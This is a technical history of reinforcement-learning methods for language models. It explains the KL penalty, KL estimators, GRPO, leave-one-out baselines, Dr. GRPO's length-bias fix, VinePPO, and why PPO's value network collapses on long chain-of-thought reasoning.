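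A λ of 0.95 and an ε of 0.2 are adequate for short responses from a capable model, but not necessarily the best values for text. They have remained the defaults. Swift, a library for training language models, still uses them for PPO, with γ set to 1.

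## 2017 to 2026: The KL penalty gets a fixed reference point

A penalty on KL divergence from the reference model kept GPT-2 fluent even after a programming error reversed its reward. TRPO and one version of PPO also restrict KL divergence, but they measure it from the old policy.

A limit measured from the old policy restricts only one update at a time, because the old policy changes with every batch. After a thousand small updates, a walking robot can behave very differently from how it started. The KL penalty in RLHF measures the distance from a frozen copy of the starting model, so it restricts the total change over training. This makes sense only if the starting model already does most things well. The two restrictions can be used together, as in GPT-2's RLHF training, where PPO clipping limited each update and the KL penalty limited their combined effect.

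### A melody generator and its frozen copy

The fixed reference point came to language models from research on music. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The melodies it generated wandered, and 63 percent of its notes belonged to passages that repeated one note excessively. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that followed rules of music theory, such as staying in key.

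These rules describe a good melody only partly, so a frozen copy of the original network supplied the rest. The training objective was

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{\text{notes}} \Big(\frac{r}{c} + \log p - \log \pi\Big)\Big]$$

Here r is the reward from the rules for one note, c sets its weight, and p and π are the probabilities that the frozen copy and the policy give that note. On average, the last two terms sum to minus the KL divergence of π from p. The term log p favours notes that were likely in real songs, and the average of −log π is the policy's entropy. One variant left out −log π, so its best policy would always play the same note in the same situation.

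Excessive repetition fell to almost zero in all three variants, and listeners clearly preferred their melodies to the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. The frozen copy assigned that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as for notes chosen at random from the 38 possible actions.

Jaques and colleagues used variants of Q-learning rather than policy gradients. They took their objective from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a "prior" policy. One of the methods they adapted, which they compared to TRPO, used the previous iteration's policy as the prior. They replaced this moving prior with the fixed network. Ziegler and colleagues credit their penalty to this work.

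### The penalty as part of the reward

For a prompt x and a response y, the 2019 experiments on GPT-2 used the reward

$$R = r - \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y|x) - \log\rho(y|x)\big]$$

where r is the reward model's score, ρ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence. Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, so each token gets its own share. In the earlier example of the lost keys, the word "keys" had a penalty of 0.05. With β = 0.1, the value for news summaries, this means that the policy makes the word e^0.5 = 1.65 times as likely as the reference model does. The end-of-text token earned a bonus of 0.01 because the policy made it slightly less likely.

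Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. First, it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. Second, labelers in the style tasks judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy near the reference model. Third, it acts as an entropy bonus, since the average of −β log π is β times the entropy. An ordinary entropy bonus favours an even spread over all 50,257 tokens, most of which would be nonsense at any given point. The penalty also contains β log ρ, so it favours variety only among plausible continuations.

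Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β after each batch:

$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

The targets were 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for positive continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Spread over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.42 per token. The target that worked best for PPO's adaptive penalty on robots was far smaller, at 0.01 per time step, but it applied to a single update, while the 10 nats applied to the whole of training.

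This controller changes β by at most 2 percent per batch, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches, whereas PPO's rule doubles or halves β in a single step. The slower rule probably suits a fixed reference point because the distance from that point builds up over about 2,000 batches instead of starting from zero with each one.

### The best policy under the penalty

A short calculation gives the policy that maximises the penalised reward for a given prompt:

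$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\rho\,e^{r/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^* = \frac{\rho\,e^{r/\beta}}{Z}$$

Dividing by Z, the sum of ρe^{r/β} over all responses, makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence from π* is zero only if π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by e^{r/β}, then rescaled.

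Suppose a question has three possible answers. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives 28, 38 and 34 percent. Smaller values of β shift more probability to C:

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
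|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Two answers with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, whatever β is. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

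Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to check how well PPO was working. For a small model with a known reward, they sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted them by e^{r/β} to estimate the highest reward possible at each KL divergence from that model. After training on two million continuations, the length of their main experiments, PPO's policies still fell well short of that maximum. Longer training closed most of the gap.

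*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, e^{r/β} is the evidence and π* is the posterior. Training approximates this posterior, and β determines how strongly the evidence is weighted. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

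They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximising reward without the penalty produces degenerate text, and that some methods that approximate a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. The argument is stronger for open-ended writing than for tasks with one best answer. In a footnote, they accept that one might reasonably want only the best output in translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

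Proponents of the Bayesian view admit that it gives little help with choosing β. It is also unclear how much benefit the penalty offers beyond early stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same distance from the reference model, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Training code estimates it from the tokens that the policy has sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. Let w be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's probability for it:

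$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

The estimator k1 applies the definition of KL divergence to one sample. It is correct on average but noisy, because it is negative whenever the reference model makes the token more likely than the policy does. The estimator k2, like the true divergence, is never negative, but it has a small bias. The estimator k3 adds w − 1 to k1. Since w averages 1 over the policy's samples, the added term averages zero and leaves k3 correct on average, while cancelling much of the noise. Because log w is never larger than w − 1, k3 is also never negative.

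Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves. The table gives the bias and the standard deviation of a single estimate, both as multiples of the true divergence.

| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

k3 is clearly the best of the three estimators for measuring the divergence. But training needs the gradient of the divergence, and differentiating a good estimator can give the wrong gradient.

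### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Programmers can put the estimate in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ziegler and colleagues put k1 in the reward. An estimate placed there is a fixed number that makes the sampled tokens more or less likely, like any other reward. If the estimate is in the loss, the software differentiates it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares responses to the same prompt instead of using a value network, made it common to put k3 in the loss.

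Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence misses part of the divergence's gradient. A change in the policy affects both the estimate for each sample and how often each sample occurs, and differentiating the estimate accounts only for the first effect.

For example, suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, giving A a probability of 10 percent and B 90 percent, while the reference model gives A 30 percent and B 70 percent. As in the earlier two-action policy, increasing a single parameter θ makes A more likely. The penalty should push θ upward with a strength of 0.12. With k1 in the loss, the derivative of the penalty is 0.9 when A is sampled and −0.1 when B is sampled. Its average is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, so the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise.

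In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried four combinations on mathematics problems, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table compares their results with the average push on θ in the two-token example.

| Estimator and place | Push on θ (correct: +0.12) | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | +0.12 | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
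| k3 in the reward | −0.08 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | +0.20 | Stable, with lower scores |
| k2 in the loss | +0.12 | Not tested |

With k3 in the reward, training makes A rarer, though it is already too rare. Because k3 is positive for any mismatch, A gets a penalty of 0.90 and B one of only 0.03. This may help explain the collapse, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the combination's high bias and variance.

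With k3 in the loss, training follows the gradient of the reversed divergence, D(ρ‖π) instead of D(π‖ρ). This still draws the policy towards the reference model, which fits with the stable training. However, the best policy is no longer ρe^{r/β}/Z. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward did better. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 6 percent higher on mathematics and 19 percent higher on physics, chemistry and biology questions. The other model scored 16 percent higher on mathematics and 4 percent higher on the science questions.

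Tang and Munos saw little difference between the correct gradient and k3 in the loss when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The policy stayed close to the reference model, so the two directions of KL divergence were nearly equal. They then used the KL divergence to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model. These models started far apart, and k3 in the loss did little to close the gap, while the correct gradient worked. The error is therefore likely to matter more in long training runs that take the policy far from its starting point.

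Even the stability of k3 in the loss may depend on the kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports sudden gradient spikes with k3 and steady training with k2 in diffusion language models. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by computing the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each position in a sampled response.

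### Dropping the penalty in reasoning RL

Meanwhile, several recipes for reasoning RL had dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty is unnecessary for training long reasoning, which can change a model a lot, whereas RLHF is meant to adjust a model without changing it much. The paper measures the benefit of its other changes one by one, but not the benefit of removing the penalty.

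The change in the type of reward is another reason. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy producing text on which the reward model is reliable, and a program that checks answers is reliable on nearly any text. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared the two kinds of reward on arithmetic puzzles, using PPO without a KL penalty. With the true reward, performance kept improving. With a reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy produced responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Adding a strong penalty blocked learning, and adding a weak one did not prevent the decline.

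*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters using PPO without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Training was stable, and the largest model beat a comparable DeepSeek model on three benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps. The policy took only one gradient step per batch, which may have contributed to the stability.

The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes direct tests of the penalty in two projects, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork-OR1. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the penalty significantly limited the length of responses, which usually become longer as models learn to reason. In Skywork-OR1, it pulled the policy back until the divergence was almost zero, and scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition levelled off. But Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and still reported large improvements, so it does not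 always prevent learning.

### What a checkable reward leaves open

Checking the answer does not stop the rest of the response from drifting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from checkable rewards but wrote text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. R1-Zero was trained with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), which did not prevent this. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which slightly lowered the model's scores.

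The penalty might also protect abilities that the training problems do not test, but the evidence is thin. With InstructGPT, even 100 times the usual penalty did not recover the losses on standard tests. Shah and colleagues found that increasing β lowered scores on the science questions as well as on mathematics. But they trained their models for only 250 steps, and forgetting might be worse in longer runs.

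DeepSeek's solution was to keep the penalty but replace the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero went through 26 reference models in 10,400 steps. The penalty could still slow sudden changes, but it no longer limited how far the policy could move over the full run, which makes it more like a trust region. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during the run, although DeepSeek's main account does not separate the effect of the resets from other factors. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces these sudden resets with a reference model that follows a moving average of the policy.

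Training on reward models for too long could still lead to reward hacking, so DeepSeek used them for general requests only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can also stabilize asynchronous training, which saves time by letting older versions of the policy generate responses while training continues. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with β = 0.005, both for k1 in the reward and for k3 in the loss. They add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

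Many researchers now leave the penalty out by default. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective without a KL term, and *DeepTool* (2026) includes the term in its formula but sets its coefficient to zero. Both are research papers, so they are only weak evidence of how the leading companies train their models.

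## 2023 to 2025: Baselines without a value network

Dropping the KL penalty removes the reference model, one of the four large networks in RLHF training. The value network takes up far more memory because it has to be trained as well as run. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the value network and the data needed to train it took up 46 percent of GPU memory, compared with 4 percent for the reward model. From 2023, several groups replaced the value network with baselines calculated from the rewards for the model's own responses.

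### Why text might not need a value network

Li and colleagues name two situations in which a value network is useful. It can average over outcomes that a single attempt cannot show when the environment is random, and it can give an estimate before an attempt ends when the environment is slow. Text generation fits neither situation well, because appending a token has a known result and a model with up to 7 billion parameters usually finishes a response within ten seconds. The only reward comes at the end, which makes the task resemble a single decision.

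Ahmadian and colleagues also expected a pretrained model's gradients to vary much less than those of a robot's policy trained from random parameters, because the pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. If so, there is little reason to accept the bias of a low λ. They tested this with PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, setting λ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with every increase in λ up to 1, whereas the best values for the walking robots of 2015 had been slightly below 1.

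With λ = 1, the value network serves only as a baseline, and a simpler baseline might do. This leads to the view of a whole response as one action. The prompt x is then the only state, and the gradient for a response y is

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y|x) = \sum_t (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t|x, y_{<t})$$

where R is the reward, b is the baseline and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before token t. The two sides are equal because the log probability of a response is the sum over its tokens. Treating the response as one action therefore doesn't change how the software computes the gradient. It changes only the baseline, which depends on the prompt and not on the text written so far.

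Some baseline is still necessary. Li and colleagues tried REINFORCE without one and found that its gradients were very noisy and its results poor. In one small batch for a Llama model, rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full pass through the data they still ranged from −8.1 to 7.6. Much of this variation comes from the prompts. A request for a story and a question about a capital city tend to earn different scores regardless of response quality, and a single average over all prompts cannot correct for that difference.

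### ReMax, leave-one-out and GRPO

ReMax gets its baseline from one additional response, ȳ, for which the model picks the most likely token at every step:

$$\hat{A} = R(x, y) - R(x, \bar{y})$$

The advantage is positive if the sampled response beats the model's default response. The default response doesn't depend on the sampled one, so by the proof for baselines, using it as the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Li and colleagues report that ReMax used about 46 percent less memory than PPO, ran about 1.6 times as fast and performed at least as well. ReMax also has no λ, clipping interval or value-network learning rate to tune.

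REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019 and Ahmadian and colleagues applied to RLHF, samples k responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

No response is wasted on the baseline alone, because every response also contributes to the gradient.

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Besides the memory cost, the paper gives a second reason for dropping the value network: with a score only at the last token, it is hard to train a network that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of G responses and measures each reward against the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

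$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

It puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective and averages first over the tokens of each response and then over the group. With |y_i| for the length of response i, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t} - \beta\,D_{i,t}\big)$$

where C is PPO's clipped term for token t of response i, with Â_i as the advantage, and D is the k3 estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model.

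DeepSeek used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 responses per question and scoring them with a reward model. The trained model solved 88.2 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7 percent of MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek took only one gradient step per batch, so the clipping in GRPO's formula had no effect.

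### Eight responses to one problem

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem, two of them are correct, and a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Leave-one-out subtracts the average reward of the other seven responses, so a correct response gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. ReMax subtracts the default response's reward, so correct and wrong responses get +1 and 0 if the default response is wrong, or 0 and −1 if it is correct.

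| Correct responses out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Leave-one-out, correct | Leave-one-out, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

GRPO includes a response's own reward in the average it subtracts, which violates the condition that a baseline must not depend on the action. This is harmless because it only rescales the advantage. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that the leave-one-out advantage equals the reward minus the full average, multiplied by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of responses per prompt. For eight responses the factor is 8/7 for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. A learning rate change cannot make up for dividing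 by the standard deviation, which varies from prompt to prompt.

If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (GRPO's formula would give 0 ÷ 0, so software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation.) The model learns nothing from such a uniform group, although generating it took as much compute as any other. Fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight are uniform when the model solves a problem half the time, but 92 percent are when it solves the problem 1 percent of the time. Groups of 64 lower the 92 percent to 53 percent, which is one argument for large groups. DAPO skips uniform groups, and later recipes such as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) reuse the rule.

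These methods therefore need a model that already succeeds occasionally. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six pretrained models by sampling eight responses to each of 500 MATH problems. With a suitable prompt format, all six solved enough problems to give reinforcement learning correct answers to reward. A walker with random parameters would rarely take a good step, but the reward it receives at every time step still distinguishes slightly better attempts from worse ones.

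### The comparison with PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO with simpler methods on the Reddit summaries from 2020 and on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on both datasets and Llama on dialogue only. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with reference responses from the datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the trained model's response.

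| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Tokens as actions, value network as baseline, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| Whole response as action, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Leave-one-out, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The second and third rows are the best test of the whole-response view. They compare a value network, which gives each token its own baseline, with a single running average for all prompts. The running average did almost equally well on two tasks and slightly better on the third, so learning a baseline for each token was not worthwhile in these experiments.

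The evidence against PPO itself is weaker. On the dialogue task, the Llama model trained with PPO averaged only 16.5 tokens per response, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out with four responses per prompt. This suggests that the PPO run went wrong, so the 32-point gap is probably not typical. The team also tried three learning rates for leave-one-out but only two for PPO, and did not check GPT-4's preferences against human preferences.

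They also found that clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss in an average batch. Turning it off did no harm and may have helped slightly. But they took only two gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 in the 2017 robot experiments. The policy had little chance to change in so few steps, which may be the main reason clipping rarely took effect.

### DeepSeek-R1 spreads GRPO

GRPO became the usual choice for reasoning RL after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on example responses. DeepSeek used simple rules to compute the reward, checking the answer, running code and checking the response's format.

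R1 itself went through more stages, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes. DeepSeek first trained the pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. Next, it combined the best of the model's own responses with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and trained on those. A second round of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as reasoning.

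R1's pretrained model had more than 600 billion parameters, so leaving out a value network of similar size saved considerable memory and computation. R1's success shows that GRPO works at this scale, but not that it works better than PPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero got strong results with PPO and a value network in the same year.

Other groups soon repeated the R1-Zero recipe on smaller open models, and so inherited two features of GRPO's formula that Liu and colleagues identified as faults in March 2025.

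### Dividing by the spread and by the length

The first fault is dividing by the standard deviation. When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is largest when half the responses are correct and shrinks towards zero as a problem gets very easy or very hard, so dividing by it gives those problems more weight. With eight responses, a problem with one correct response gets about 1.5 times the weight of a problem with four. With 64 responses, a problem with one correct response gets about four times the weight of a problem with 32.

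PPO2 also divides advantages by a standard deviation, but it uses one value for the whole batch, so prompts keep their relative weights. It is unclear whether GRPO's additional weight is harmful. Even with it, the average absolute advantage is larger for a problem with four correct responses out of eight (1.00) than for a problem with one (0.66). Someone who wants the model to learn from hard problems might want the additional weight, although the formula then no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

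The second fault comes from the factor 1/|y_i|, which averages over the tokens of a response. Suppose, in the example with two correct responses, that one wrong response has 200 tokens and another has 1,000. Both have an advantage of −0.58, but each token's share is −0.0029 in the short response and −0.00058 in the long one. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token on a wrong response by making it longer. Among correct responses, shorter ones are reinforced more per token.

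R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the growth. They also found that R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often than the pretrained model did, but that responses in which it did so weren't necessarily more accurate.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is the reward minus the group average, and the objective adds up the tokens instead of averaging them. Wrong responses then stopped getting longer, while accuracy stayed about the same as with GRPO. The team used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 27 hours on eight processors. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7 to 43.3 percent, or from 5 to 13 of the 30 problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), another reproduction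 of R1-Zero, keeps the standard deviation but divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that a token counts equally in long and short responses.

The length bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source versions of PPO for language models and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code. Pretraining packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so there the division only rescales the loss. Because responses vary in length, the same division changes what the model learns when it is applied to them.

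### The same credit for every token

ReMax, leave-one-out and GRPO all give every token of a response the same advantage. If a response contains a mistake but corrects it and reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with everything else. Over many responses the mistake will more often lead to failure, so the updates are correct on average, but they are noisy. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which the reward model scores each reasoning step instead of the whole response. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onward. This version needs a reward model that can reliably judge unfinished reasoning.

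*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) credits individual steps without a value network or a judge. It starts several attempts from the same intermediate state, an idea taken from the "vine" variant in the 2015 TRPO paper. In robotics, this requires putting the robot back into exactly that state. Some simulators allow it, but a physical robot halfway through a fall can't return to an earlier moment. With text it is easy, because the software can feed the prompt and the tokens so far to the model again.

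VinePPO splits a response into reasoning steps. At each boundary between steps, it samples K new continuations from the current policy and estimates the value as the share that reach the correct answer. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and all tokens in the step share that advantage. VinePPO doesn't train the policy on these continuations.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. It should find the x for which f(x) is 4, but it proposes to calculate f(4). That step gets an advantage of −0.6. All later steps get 0 because, after that mistake, they don't change the chance of a correct answer. GRPO would have penalised every step equally, including the harmless restatement of the problem at the start.

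Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO and leave-one-out on GSM8K and MATH, using models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. They trained every method on 64 responses per problem. With K = 9, VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, with a larger lead on the harder MATH problems. The table compares it with PPO on MATH.

| | 1.1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
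|---|---|---|
| Time per training step, PPO | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Time per training step, VinePPO | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Reduction in total time to reach it | 3.0 times less | 1.51 times less |

The VinePPO paper also tested the accuracy of PPO's value network by estimating the true value at each step from 256 continuations. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the network's predictions were within 0.05 of that estimate at most 65 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 percent for VinePPO. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the network did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied.

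The value network could evidently distinguish easy problems from hard ones but not good steps from bad ones. A standard check would not have revealed this weakness, because the network's predictions explained 70 to 90 percent of the variation in the true values, which normally indicates a well-trained network. A group average can distinguish easy problems from hard ones just as well, which may be why GRPO loses so little by having no value network.

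PPO and VinePPO differ in more than the accuracy of their values. PPO worked best with λ = 1, so errors in its value network added noise to the gradient but did not bias it. VinePPO uses the difference between two neighbouring values, which corresponds to λ = 0. It therefore removes the noise from later steps as well as improving the baseline, and the experiments do not show how much each change contributed.

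These results qualify Ahmadian and colleagues' conclusion that there is no need to model unfinished responses. Their test showed that a learned value network added little for short summaries and dialogue. VinePPO shows that crediting individual steps accurately helps on mathematics problems, where one step can decide the outcome.

The responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, and the compute VinePPO needs rises steeply with length. With K = 9, a response of ten equal steps requires continuations totaling about 50 times its length. A response with 100 steps of the same size is ten times as long, and its continuations total about 450 times its length. For reasoning that runs to many thousands of tokens, a working value network would need much less compute, and in 2025 several groups tried to repair the value network.

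## 2025 to 2026: The value network fails on long reasoning and is repaired

The standard value network failed once responses ran to thousands of tokens. Yuan, Yue and colleagues documented this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They fine-tuned the model on a few dozen example responses, then trained it on competition mathematics using PPO with λ = 0.95 and no KL penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. As soon as PPO began, responses became much shorter and scores on the AIME competition fell. PPO scored 5.6 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for GRPO.

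Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance blame the value network's failure on two habits carried over from RLHF: setting λ to 0.95 and starting the value network from the reward model. They trace the 0.95 to MuJoCo and Atari, where rewards add up over an episode and make the return very noisy. A reasoning model gets one score at the end, so they doubt that its value network needs the noise reduction that a λ of 0.95 provides.

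### Why the responses shrank

The program that checked the answers did not take the length of the reasoning into account, so the pressure towards short responses had to come from the advantages. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages against token position and found that the estimates were too high for early tokens, with larger errors the earlier the token came.

Copying the value network from a reward model caused this error. Reward models are trained to score only complete responses, so the copy initially predicts low rewards for unfinished text, and its predictions rise as the text nears completion. Each one-step error δ is then slightly positive even if the token contributed nothing, and GAE adds up these errors over all the tokens that follow.

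A simplified example shows how this can favour short answers. Suppose a response normally has 1,000 tokens, and the predicted value rises evenly from −2 to 0, or by 0.002 per token. Halfway through, the prediction is −1. If the model finishes its reasoning, it answers correctly half the time, for an average reward of 0. If it answers immediately, it is right only a quarter of the time, for an average of −0.5.

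| Choice halfway through | Average reward | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Continue reasoning | 0 | +0.04 | +1 |

Answering immediately (treated here as a single step) replaces the pessimistic prediction of −1 with a real reward of −0.5, so its advantage is +0.5. Continuing leads to another state that the network underrates. With λ = 0.95, the errors of 0.002 per step add up to only 0.002 ÷ 0.05 = 0.04, and the real reward is too many steps away to add much. PPO therefore reinforces the worse choice much more strongly. With λ = 1, the advantages rank the choices correctly even with the same faulty network.

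### How the final reward fades

When GAE estimates the advantage of a token n steps before the final one, it multiplies the final token's error, which includes the reward, by λ^n. With λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.29 at 24 tokens, about the length of GPT-2's story continuations in 2019. It is 0.006 at 100 tokens and 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000.

An accurate value network would make this fading much less harmful, because the predicted value would drop as soon as a token ruined the solution. As Schulman and colleagues noted in 2015, λ below 1 causes bias only when the value network is inaccurate.

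The value network was inaccurate partly because the same λ determined its training targets, a convention from OpenAI's ppo2 code. A thousand tokens before the end of a response, the target consisted almost entirely of the network's own later predictions. Because the weights fade with distance, each round of training with λ = 0.95 carries information about the real reward back only about 20 tokens, unless the network generalises from later positions to earlier ones. Real rewards correct a robot's value network during the task, but a language model receives none until the response ends, so errors the value network inherited from the reward model could last long enough for the policy to learn to stop early.

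### Pretraining the value network and separating the two λs

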